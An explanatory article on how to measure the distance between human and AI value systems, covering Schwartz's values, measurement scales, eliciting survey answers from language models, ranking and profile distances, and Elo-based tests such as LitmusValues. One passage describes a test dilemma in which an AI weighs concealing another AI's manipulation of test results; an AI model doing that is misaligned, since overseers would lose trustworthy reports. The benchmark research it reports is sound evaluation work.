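# Measuring how far apart two value systems are, for humans and AI models

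## What a value system is and what a distance between two of them is

A value system is the set of things that a person, a group or an AI model treats as important, and their relative priority. Two people may both care about family, safety and wealth but differ over which they would give up first. A distance between two value systems expresses such differences as a number, which is zero when the systems match and grows as they diverge. Political scientists and psychologists have used surveys to compare countries in this way for decades. More recently, AI researchers have given the same surveys to language models, the programs behind chatbots, to find out whose values the models' answers resemble. The people a model is compared with are its target population. The distance depends on how the researcher represents the value systems, and different representations can lead to opposite conclusions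 about the same pair.

### Values and their arrangement

Much of this work starts from a definition by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values in *Basic Human Values* as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values differ from attitudes because they hold across situations, while an attitude concerns a particular object or action. For example, opposition to a new motorway is an attitude that might come from valuing nature. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) also distinguish values from beliefs (what someone takes to be true) and preferences (what someone selects over something else).

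Schwartz names ten basic values. He derives them from people's biological needs, the demands of coordinating with others, and what groups need to survive.

| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
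| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards of competence | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness |
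| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so self-direction at the bottom is next to universalism at the top. Conformity and tradition share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and a single act can often serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping others who need help, and seeking novelty undermines long-standing customs. Two axes summarise the circle, one between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

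Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. Researchers in 18 countries also added locally important items that they thought the survey might have missed, and these fitted into the existing ten values. That is decent evidence that the list is complete, though he grants that nobody can test this definitively.

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats the circle of values as a continuum that researchers can divide into as many or as few values as is useful, so the number ten is not fixed. A refined version of the theory has 19. The choice of list can change the distance between two value systems. The refined version splits universalism into three values (concern for people, concern for nature, and tolerance) but leaves achievement whole, so a researcher who adds up disagreements value by value counts universalism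 three times with the list of 19 and once with the list of ten.

### Five ways to write a value system down

The simplest form of a value system is a ranking, which lists values from most to least important. This fits Schwartz's (2022) view that the relative importance of values guides what people do, because almost any action serves some values at the expense of others. But a ranking doesn't show how much more important one value is than another. Someone who puts benevolence slightly above power can have the same ranking as someone who would never sacrifice benevolence for power.

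A value profile is a list of importance scores, one for each value in a fixed set. It shows how large the gaps between a person's scores are, and whether the person rates everything high or everything low. When the profile belongs to a group, each score is usually an average, which hides disagreement. A country where everyone rates tradition 3.5 out of 6 and a country split evenly between 1 and 6 have the same score.

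A distribution of answers, meaning the share of the population that chose each option, preserves the disagreement within the population. Researchers usually record a separate distribution for each question, called a marginal distribution, which doesn't show how people's answers to different questions are related. Suppose that in one town half the residents care about both security and tradition while the other half care about neither. In a second town, half care only about security and half only about tradition. A pollster who asks about each value separately finds that 50 percent of residents care about it in both towns.

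A value system can also be written as a table of those connections, with correlations that show which values rise and fall together from person to person. Schwartz's circle is a picture of such a table. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) examines these correlations in language models because they show whether a set of answers could plausibly have come from one person. For example, people who rate dominance over others highly seldom rate benevolence highly, so answers that combine the two look incoherent. However, a correlation table doesn't show how important each value is. Two populations can have the same negative correlation between power and benevolence even if one ranks power first and the other ranks it last.

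Economists and some AI researchers use a fifth form, the utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. It is the most explicit form about trade-offs because it covers every choice among the outcomes in its domain, but it doesn't record the reasons for those choices. For example, if one forester protects a wood for its birds and another protects it for its timber in thirty years, both of their utility functions rank "left standing this year" above "felled this year".

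No form contains all the information in the others. A set of scores determines a ranking, but average scores do not determine a correlation table, or vice versa.

### What makes a number a distance

Mathematicians reserve the word metric for a distance with a few properties that physical distance has. Write d(x, y) for the distance between value systems x and y. Then for all x, y and z:

- d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are identical.
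- d(x, y) = d(y, x), so the direction of travel makes no difference.
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour through a third system never shortens the trip.

A distance is never negative. Textbooks often list this as a separate condition, but it follows from the others. Going from x to y and back can't be shorter than the distance from x to itself, so 0 = d(x, x) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, x) = 2d(x, y).

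The detour rule, usually called the triangle inequality, lets us use two known distances to put an upper limit on a third. If a new model is within 0.1 of an older one, and the older one is within 0.2 of a population, the new model is at most 0.3 from that population. This limit may not hold for a similarity score that breaks the rule.

Researchers often want to relax the requirement that only identical things have distance zero. For example, a distance that compares only how two people rank their values is zero whenever the rankings match, even if their scores differ. Such a distance is called a pseudometric, which meets all the other requirements for a metric but can be zero between things that are not identical. This is acceptable as long as the researcher deliberately chose which differences to ignore.

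Symmetry is more open to dispute. In *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries*, Vieira, Lohmann and colleagues (2022) objected that the usual measures of cultural distance are symmetric by construction, although one country may adopt features of another's culture without the reverse happening. They built asymmetric indices for 16 countries from Facebook users' interests in food and drink. The relation between a model and a population can be asymmetric too. If a population treats five values as important and a model treats only three of those five as important, the model has no values foreign to the population but lacks two that the population holds. A symmetric distance is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish values the model adds from values it leaves out.

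### Which comparisons the scores allow

A formula can satisfy all the axioms and still give meaningless results, because the numbers put into it may carry less information than they appear to. The encyclopedia entry *Measurement in Science* gives the standard example that 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30, since the scale's zero is arbitrary. It also notes that when people rate their agreement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason why the steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 should represent equal differences in strength of opinion.

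The usual terms for types of measurement scale come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they record. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured, so only the unit and the zero point can change. This means replacing each x with ax + b, where a is positive, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

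A distance is meaningful only if the conclusions drawn from it still hold after any rescaling that the data allow. For example, two neighbours might rate tradition 2 and 3, while two others rate it 5 and 6. If the ratings form an interval scale, the two pairs are equally far apart, and they remain so if every rating is multiplied by 10 and increased by 7, which makes both gaps 10. If the ratings are only ordinal, any relabelling that preserves their order is allowed. Changing the top rating from 6 to 9 makes the gaps 1 and 4, so the data don't support the claim that the pairs are equally far apart.

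Most value questionnaires fall between these cases. Schwartz's scale runs from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", with more options on the favourable side because respondents in pretests used that side more. Neighbouring answers on the favourable side may well be closer in meaning than neighbouring answers on the unfavourable side. Stevens thought that most psychological scales were ordinal, and that averages computed on them are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. He also admitted that banning such averages would do no good, since they often lead to useful results.

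Statisticians have argued about this rule ever since. In *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, Hand (1996) says Stevens's reasoning appears sound, but reports the objection that statistical procedures rest on assumptions about how numbers are distributed and work wherever the numbers come from. Hand attributes much of the dispute to different aims. Some researchers want numbers that represent real relations among things, while others want numbers that predict. If the aim is to predict how two groups will vote, researchers may use a distance between raw ratings as long as it predicts well. The claim that one model's values really are closer to a population's than another model's needs more justification, and Stevens's test seems the right one for it.

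Respondents may also use the same scale differently. If one person habitually answers a point lower than another, the "+ b" differs between them, and we can safely compare only ratings from the same person.

### Where the human scores come from

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people in a sentence or two each, such as a woman for whom having a good time is important, and respondents mark how much each person is like them. The revised version has 57 of these portraits, three for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory.

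The European Social Survey has used a short form of the questionnaire, the Human Values Scale, since the survey began in 2002. *The Human Values Scale* (European Social Survey, 2023) lists human values among the core topics of every round. For the 2025–26 round, the organisers replaced the 21 items with 20 shorter, gender-neutral ones. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues caution in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (2025) that researchers cannot directly compare scores from the old and new versions. They expect the relative importance of the values to stay largely stable, but did not yet have data to check this.

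The World Values Survey asks about religion, politics, family and other topics. It has run since 1981 in over 120 countries, and its eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* overview. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed its results into a map with two axes, which the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly tracks the role of religious doctrine. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and tracks how far people plan their lives free of kinship obligations. Anyone can measure the distance between two countries on the map, but two countries at the same spot may still disagree about everything the axes leave out.

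Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys cover current affairs as well as religion and social life. Interviewers for the 2026 round worked in three dozen countries between February and May (Pew Research Center, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*, 2026). Many of the questions concern attitudes in Schwartz's sense, such as confidence in a foreign leader. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), an early comparison of language models with national populations, uses a question set called GlobalOpinionQA, with 2,203 questions from Pew and only 353 from the World Values Survey. A distance computed on it is therefore largely a distance between opinions.

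### How to make a language model answer a survey

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One way to get a survey answer is to give the model the question with its options and read the probabilities it assigns, for the first token of its reply, to the tokens that stand for each option. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) explains that several tokens can stand for the same option, such as "Don" and "donald" for Donald Trump, so researchers add their probabilities together.

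Reading a model's token probabilities gives a full distribution over the answers from a single query, but that distribution can mislead. Suppose options A, B and C get probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.50 goes to words that would begin a refusal or a longer explanation. Rescaling the three answers to total 100 percent gives 60, 30 and 10 percent, which hides the half of the probability that went elsewhere. Many commercial providers also reveal only the few most likely tokens, so some options may have no reported probability.

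The alternative is to sample the model's answers many times and count them. Rozen and colleagues gave the 57-item questionnaire to each of six models 300 times, with all the items in one conversation. They repeated this at two settings of temperature, the parameter that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the model nearly always picks its most likely token, so repeated runs of one prompt show little spread. The spread of a model's sampled answers therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chose.

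Sampling whole questionnaires shows which answers go together, unlike reading off probabilities one question at a time. However, according to *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), the answers can depend on the order of the items and on the model's own earlier replies. The same review describes a variant in which the model states its probabilities as numbers in its reply.

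The method used to get answers from a model affects the results. *QSTN* (2025) compares eight methods on ten models with downloadable weights, using questions on political attitudes from a US election survey. It advises against reading token probabilities, which gave answers that didn't match the human ones well, and suggests first trying restricted generation, where the model can output only one of the permitted answers. However, the models in those tests were predicting the answers of people described to them, so it is less clear whether the methods would rank the same way for measuring a model's own priorities.

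The two distributions also differ in kind, since the human one shows variation across people and the model's shows variation across repeated samples from one system. Rozen and colleagues found that plain prompting did not produce anything like a population of human personas, and that they had to tell the model what sort of person to answer as. There is also serious doubt about whether a questionnaire built for people measures anything stable in a model.

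### Four models and one target

An invented example with five of Schwartz's values illustrates the choices. Each value is rated from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). In the new European scale, the items include helping the people close to you (benevolence), developing your own opinions (self-direction), being personally safe (security), following traditions (tradition) and being wealthy (power). T is the average profile of a target population. P, Q, R and S are the profiles of four language models, averaged over many runs, so they can include fractions such as 4.4.

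| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Tradition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (target) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| P | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| R | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| S | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Which model is closest to the target? It is worth settling on an answer before reading on.

Every rating in P is one point too low, so the gaps between values are exactly right. If the low ratings reflect only a habit of choosing smaller numbers, P and T have the same values. Q is the only one of the four with both the right order and the right average rating, but its ratings for the values the population cares about most and least are nearly the same. R matches the population's ratings exactly on the three most important values but ranks power above tradition. S matches them exactly on the three least important values but ranks self-direction above benevolence.

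Each of the four is therefore the closest on some reasonable reading, and further calculation won't settle the matter, because the answer depends on which differences count. Someone who worries about a model that seeks control over people and resources will mind R's swap far more than S's, even though both exchange two neighbouring ratings. Someone who treats the ratings as only ordinal has no grounds for calling the two swaps equal in size. Anyone who agrees with Schwartz that priorities guide action will not count P's low scores against it, and will want to know whether a model with priorities as weak as Q's would act on them at all.

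## Comparing value priorities as rankings

Models P and Q rank the five values in the same order as the target population, and many value theorists would say that this order is what matters when comparing value systems. Schwartz holds that people's ordered priorities characterise them as individuals, and the European Social Survey describes whole cultures by their priorities too. The reasoning is that most people approve of kindness, safety and success when they consider each one alone, so their approval does little to tell them apart, and it is more informative to know which value they give up when two conflict.

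Rankings also work even if the ratings are only ordinal, and a habit of choosing low numbers, which might explain P's scores, doesn't affect them.

### Counting disagreements

Kendall's distance is the number of pairs of values that two rankings put in opposite orders. With n values there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five values give ten. Many papers report Kendall's tau instead, which rescales the distance K to run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones:

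tau = 1 − 2K / (number of pairs)

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each value moves between the two rankings. Spearman's correlation, written rho, squares those moves, so one long move counts for more than several short ones. If a value moves by m places, then

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of m²) / (n(n² − 1))

The table compares the four models with T, and adds three invented rankings.

| Compared with T | Kendall's distance | tau | Footrule | rho |
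|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R (tradition and power swapped) | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 |
| S (benevolence and self-direction swapped) | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Power moved from last to first | 4 | 0.2 | 8 | 0 |
| Benevolence and tradition swapped | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0.1 |
| T reversed | 10 | −1 | 12 | −1 |

Moving power to the top reverses only the four pairs that include power, but it also pushes every other value down a place. By Kendall's distance, the resulting ranking is closer to T than the one with benevolence and tradition swapped, but by the footrule it is further away. Diaconis and Graham (1977) proved in *Spearman's Footrule as a Measure of Disarray* that the footrule is never smaller than Kendall's distance and never more than twice as large. For R and S, it is exactly twice as large. The choice of distance can therefore change which of two models comes out closer, but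 it can't turn a small distance into a large one.

### Ties and the Kemeny-Snell axioms

Real rankings often contain ties. In 1962 the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell listed conditions that a distance between rankings with ties ought to meet, and proved that only one distance meets them all. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) and *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (2015) both set out the conditions:

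- The distance is a metric, and d(x, z) = d(x, y) + d(y, z) exactly when y lies between x and z. This means that on every pair of values, y's verdict matches that of x or z or falls between them, as a tie falls between two opposite orders.
- Renaming the values changes nothing.
- If two rankings differ only in how they order one run of neighbouring values, the distance depends on that run alone and not on where in the list it comes.
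- The smallest distance above zero is 1.

In each ranking, a pair of values scores 1 if the first ranks higher, −1 if it ranks lower, and 0 if they tie. The distance is the sum, over all pairs, of the absolute differences between the two rankings' scores. A reversed pair adds 2, and a pair tied in only one ranking adds 1. For rankings without ties, the distance is twice Kendall's, as *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (2026) points out, so R and S are each at distance 2 from T.

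Q shows why ties matter. Its average ratings run from 4.4 down to 3.6, and its distance from T is zero. If we round the averages to the nearest answer on the questionnaire, all five become 4 and every pair is tied. Q's distance from T is then 10, which is half the maximum of 20 and five times the distance of R or S. Both distances are correct, but the first counts differences of 0.2 and the second ignores them. Anyone who ranks averages therefore needs a rule for how large a difference must be to count.

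### Weighting the disagreements

R and S are equally far from T, although S disagrees with the population about its most important value and R about its least important. The third condition guarantees this result. *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (2012) notes that for rankings without ties this condition follows from the others, so dropping it alone would not change the result.

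A list of three values shows why. Suppose that swapping first and second place moves a ranking by a distance a, and swapping second and third moves it by b. We can reverse the list by swapping neighbours in two ways. One is to swap the top pair, then the bottom pair, then the top pair again, for a total of 2a + b. The other is to swap the bottom pair, then the top pair, then the bottom pair again, for a total of a + 2b. Every ranking along both routes lies between the original list and its reverse, so by the first condition both totals must equal the distance between those two lists, which means a = b.

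A researcher who wants the top of the list to count for more therefore has to give up the requirement that distances add exactly along every route. *Novel Distance Measures for Vote Aggregation* (2012) relaxes the axioms and derives the weighted Kendall distance, which weights each swap of two neighbours by their position. One simple choice gives a weight of n − i to swapping places i and i + 1. With five values, this puts S at distance 4 from T, and R at distance 1 from T.

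Other weighting schemes reduce the penalty for a reversed pair much faster down the ranking. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, multiply the position weights of the two items in each reversed pair. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) combines this formula with weights that halve at each place, which puts S at a distance of 1/4 from T and R at 1/256. S is therefore 64 times as far from T as R is, compared with four times under the simpler scheme. The survey data give no reason to prefer either ratio.

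Rank-biased overlap is a similarity score that also emphasises the top. For each depth d, it takes the share of the top d values that the two lists have in common. It then averages these shares, giving each depth p times the weight of the one above it. If we count the lists as identical beyond fifth place, p = 0.5 gives S a similarity to T of 0.50 and R a similarity of 0.98. With p = 0.9, S rises to 0.90 and R stays at 0.98. The measure works when researchers know only the top of each list or when the lists share only some items, so it suits open-ended questions such as "what matters most to you?" But it handles ties awkwardly. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi, 2024) explains that users of the original version had to break ties at random or by some arbitrary rule. It offers three variants that handle ties properly and shows that their scores can differ substantially from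 the original's.

It may also matter which values change places. Kumar and Vassilvitskii worked on web search, where swapping two nearly identical results makes little difference, so in their measure each reversed pair adds an amount D to the distance, and D is larger the more the two items differ. For values, a natural choice of D is the number of steps between them on Schwartz's circle. If conformity and tradition count as one wedge, universalism and benevolence are one step apart, while benevolence and achievement are four steps apart, which is the maximum. This seems clearly better than treating all swaps alike, but it doesn't separate R from S, because tradition and power are two steps apart (by way of security), and so are benevolence and self-direction (by way of universalism).

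Someone worried about models that seek power can instead give each value its own weight and count each reversed pair as the product of its two weights, which is another of Kumar and Vassilvitskii's definitions. If power has a weight of 3 and every other value a weight of 1, R is at distance 3 and S at distance 1. The top-weighted distances put R and S in the opposite order. Weighting by similarity and weighting by value both drop the condition that renaming the values leaves the distance unchanged. They are right to drop it, because power is meant to be treated as more than a label. However, the researcher has to defend the weights on moral grounds.

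Researchers also have to decide how to treat values missing from a ranking. Suppose a model's answers show only that it ranks benevolence above power. *A New Correlation Coefficient for Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (2018) reviews two forms of the Kemeny-Snell distance, a "projected" form that compares only the items in both rankings and a normalised form. Both would put the model at distance zero from T, although nine of the ten pairs remain untested. If the model had ranked power above benevolence, the projected distance would be only 2, the same as for R, while a distance expressed as a share of the tested pairs would be at its maximum. A researcher who believes that a model ignores the values it never mentions could also tie them all in last place. That is reasonable if the model was free to name any value, but not if the survey left those values out.

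### How LitmusValues ranks a model's values

Researchers can get a ranking without ratings by having respondents choose between two values at a time. Psychologists do this with people. For example, in *On the Relative Importance of Personal Values*, Schweiger Gallo, Bilsky and colleagues (2015) tested Schwartz's theory with computerised paired comparisons.

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built LitmusValues, a test of this kind for AI models. They condensed the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models into 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness, care and creativity. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, expand each of 1,040 short questions about AI risk into ten detailed dilemmas. The test set, AIRiskDilemmas, is a random 3,000 of these. In one dilemma, an AI system learns that another AI has been manipulating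 its test results, and must decide whether to conceal this so that promising trials for terminally ill patients can continue.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values that support each of the two actions. Human annotators rated how strongly the listed values supported the actions in 150 of the dilemmas, and the average rating was 4.25 out of 5. The model under test must pick one action, and its choice counts as a win for every value that supports that action and a loss for every value that supports the other.

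Chiu and colleagues turn these wins and losses into a ranking with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The gap between two ratings gives the chance that value i beats value j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of j − rating of i) / 400))

After each contest, Elo adds points to the winner's score and subtracts them from the loser's, with larger changes for more surprising results. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve to convert score differences into win probabilities, but in different units. It gives each value a score s, and i beats j with probability e^s(i) / (e^s(i) + e^s(j)). Bradley-Terry fits all the results at once, while Elo goes through them one at a time, so its scores depend on the order of the results. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) compared the two on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people judge chatbots' answers side by side. When A beat B and B beat C in most of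 their contests, Bradley-Terry's final ranking kept that order 77 percent of the time and Elo's 68 percent.

Chiu and colleagues tested more than 20 models, the newest from spring 2025. Every developer's flagship model ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning were consistently near the bottom. Their rankings of care differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 ranked it tenth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eleventh.

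The rankings based on models' choices also differed sharply from those based on their answers when Chiu and colleagues asked directly which of two values mattered more. The correlation (rho) between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Privacy ranked 14th in both models' answers and first in their choices.

Some evidence suggests that the ratings reflect real differences between models. Across 28 models, those with a higher rating for privacy did better on HarmBench, a separate test of whether models resist harmful requests (rho = 0.51), and those with a higher rating for care did worse (rho = −0.48). But the ranks derived from these ratings could still be unreliable.

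### Near-ties and forced choices

Converting ratings to ranks makes every gap between adjacent values look the same size. GPT-4.1's seventh, eighth and ninth values are professionalism, wisdom and freedom, with ratings of 1020, 1017 and 1014. By the Elo formula, professionalism would beat freedom in only 50.9 percent of contests.

The disagreement over care shrinks in the same way. Care ranks third for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a rating of 1017, and tenth for GPT-4.1, with a rating of 1000. Each model's ratings average 1000, so care would beat an average value 52 percent of the time in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50 percent of the time in GPT-4.1. Seven places in the ranking amount to a difference of only two percentage points because Gemini 2.5 Pro, like Q, rates its values almost equally. In DeepSeek V3, care has a rating of 1066, which means a 59 percent chance of beating an average value. GPT-4.1 therefore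 differs much more from DeepSeek V3 than from Gemini 2.5 Pro about care, but a table of ranks makes the two disagreements look alike.

Forced choices also don't show when a model is indifferent between two values. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the LitmusValues comparison on 24 models but let them answer that two options were equal or that it depended. When asked about values in the abstract, models gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. Some versions of Mistral-3-8B also gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas.

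Letting models answer neutrally changed the apparent gap between what they claim to value and what they choose. When Llama 3.1 405B could be neutral about abstract values but still had to choose in dilemmas, the correlation between its two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could be neutral in both settings, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Mahajan and colleagues discarded the neutral answers before ranking because Spearman's correlation needs rankings with few ties. These last correlations therefore rest on the few decisive choices that remained. The Kemeny-Snell distance can handle many ties, and it seems a better choice for models that are so often neutral, since it would count indifference as part of the value system.

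### Cycles

Some sets of choices don't fit any ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models with downloadable weights to choose between pairs of items. One task used the Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

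Random noise could produce an occasional cycle like this. To rule it out, Chawla and colleagues tested a rule that Elo, Bradley-Terry and similar rating methods all imply. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. They measured how badly each AI model broke this rule and compared that with the most that a single ranking plus noise could explain. In nearly all cases, the violations exceeded that limit. They remained when the wording and order of the options were held fixed.

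They suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: benevolence over self-direction over security, self-direction over security over benevolence, and security over benevolence over self-direction. Benevolence then beats self-direction, self-direction beats security, and security beats benevolence, each in two out of three contests. If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry gives all three values the same score. The model looks indifferent, although it has a strict order every time it chooses.

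A mixture of rankings often predicted choices on unseen pairs better than a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas. The largest component (59 percent weight) favored children and pregnant women, while another (26 percent) favored doctors and executives over them. A single ranking was enough for Google's Gemma 4 31B, and it resembled the largest human component (rho = 0.68). A single distance between Gemma and "the human ranking" would leave out the second component.

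Cycles in a model's choices are not enough to show that it holds several value systems, because the same patterns appeared when models judged which of two cities had more people, a question with a right answer. Denver came third in some of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers and 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about Denver's population. Chawla and colleagues also have no independent check that the fitted rankings correspond to anything inside the models.

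### The mix of dilemmas

Cycles also make a ranking depend on which questions the researcher asked. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that when choices are not transitive, Elo ratings depend on which options are matched against each other. In the three-way cycle above, suppose a test contains hundreds of dilemmas for two of the pairs but almost none that set security against benevolence. Benevolence then comes first and security last. If the rare pair is instead benevolence against self-direction, benevolence comes last, even though the model's dispositions are the same.

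*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) shows that Elo can get the order wrong when some pairs are more likely to meet than others, even if the underlying preferences are transitive. When all pairs are equally likely to meet, Elo gives the same order as average win rates, but the pairings in AIRiskDilemmas are uneven because they depend on which values happened to fit each story. Most actions also have several values behind them, so a value can gain points by often appearing alongside a stronger one. In one published example, protection supports both actions, so the choice doesn't show how highly the model ranks it. *RobotValues* (2026), a test of models that control household robots, excludes pairs in which both actions serve the same value.

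*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) corrects for some pairs of values appearing in more dilemmas than others. For each pair, it divides the number of times the model favours one value by the number of dilemmas between the two. It then averages each value's rates across all the values it is paired with, so that a rare pairing counts as much as a common one. This seems a sensible default for any test with uneven pairings.

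Even with equal counts, the ranking depends on what the dilemmas are about. When Chiu and colleagues separated the values that affected humans from those that affected other AI systems, justice ranked 6.9 places higher on average for humans, and communication 6.3 places lower. A test with more dilemmas about AI systems would therefore produce a different ranking from the same model. Dilemmas also differ in their stakes, and a value that wins nine trivial dilemmas can outrank one that wins only when lives are at risk. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes an earlier proof that when choices depend on circumstances the fitted model doesn't include, Bradley-Terry orders options by how often they win rather than by their expected utility.

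The test format matters when comparing a model with a human population, because most human rankings come from questionnaires. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' priorities among Schwartz's values on a questionnaire with their priorities in concrete conflicts. On average, about eight of the ten models shifted in the same direction between the two on any given value, and all ten did on tradition and benevolence. If a researcher ranks a population by questionnaire and a model by dilemmas, part of the distance between them comes from the change of format. Giving both the same dilemmas avoids this problem. Chawla and colleagues could do so because the Moral Machine had already collected human answers.

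## Comparing value profiles as sets of scores

Model Q ranks the five values in the same order as the target population, T, but with only small gaps between its scores. A distance computed from the scores takes the size of these gaps into account, so it can distinguish Q from T. It can also reflect differences that a researcher would rather ignore, such as P's uniformly low ratings.

### Elevation, scatter and shape

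In 1949 the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed dividing the information in a profile into its level, scatter and shape. In 1953 Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser used this division to work out how similarity measures depend on each part, according to *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity* (Budescu, 1980).

Elevation, the usual name for the level, is the average of a profile's scores. Scatter is how far the scores spread around that average, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squared differences from it. Shape is the pattern of highs and lows that remains after subtracting the elevation from each score and dividing by the scatter. T has an elevation of 4, and its scores differ from 4 by 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, which gives a scatter of √10, or 3.16. Q has the same elevation and shape, but its scatter is 0.63.

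Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two profiles, with each value as a separate direction in space. To get it, square the gap between the two scores for each value, add the squares and take the square root. Suppose two profiles of n values have scatters s₁ and s₂. Let r be the correlation between their scores, which is 1 if the shapes are identical and −1 if they are mirror images. Then the square of the Euclidean distance D splits into three terms:

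D² = n × (elevation gap)² + (s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁s₂(1 − r)

This follows from writing each score as the profile's elevation plus a deviation. The elevation gap is the same for all n values, so it contributes n times its square. The deviations contribute s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂, which rearranges into the last two terms. The cross term between the elevation gap and the deviations is zero because the deviations in each profile add up to zero.

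| Compared with T | Elevation term | Scatter term | Shape term | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.24 |
| Q | 0 | 6.4 | 0 | 2.53 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |

Each model differs from T in only one component. Euclidean distance puts R and S closest to T, although only they order the values differently from the population. If priorities are what matter, R and S should be furthest from T.

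The shape term also depends on the scatters, so a disagreement about priorities adds little to the distance when one profile is nearly flat. A model that always answers in the middle of the scale is never very far from any person or population. For example, a model that rates every value 4 is 3.16 from both T and a population with exactly the opposite priorities, although those two populations are 6.32 apart.

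### What the common measures keep

City-block distance, also called Manhattan distance, adds up the gaps without squaring them. Like Euclidean distance, it depends on elevation, scatter and shape together. The two measures can rank profiles differently because squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones with the same total. P has five gaps of 1 from T, while Q's gaps are 1.6, 0.8, 0, 0.8 and 1.6. Q is closer to T than P is by city-block distance, but further away by Euclidean distance.

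Cosine similarity treats each profile as an arrow from zero and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It equals the sum of the products of the two profiles' scores, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. Multiplying all of a profile's scores by the same positive number doesn't change the similarity, but adding the same number to all of them does. Cosine similarity therefore mixes shape with some information about elevation and scatter. Profile correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each profile's elevation from its scores, which leaves only shape.

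| Compared with T | City-block | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 2.24 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Q | 4.8 | 2.53 | 0.964 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 1.41 | 0.989 | 0.9 |
| S | 2 | 1.41 | 0.989 | 0.9 |
| T reversed | 12 | 6.32 | 0.778 | −1 |

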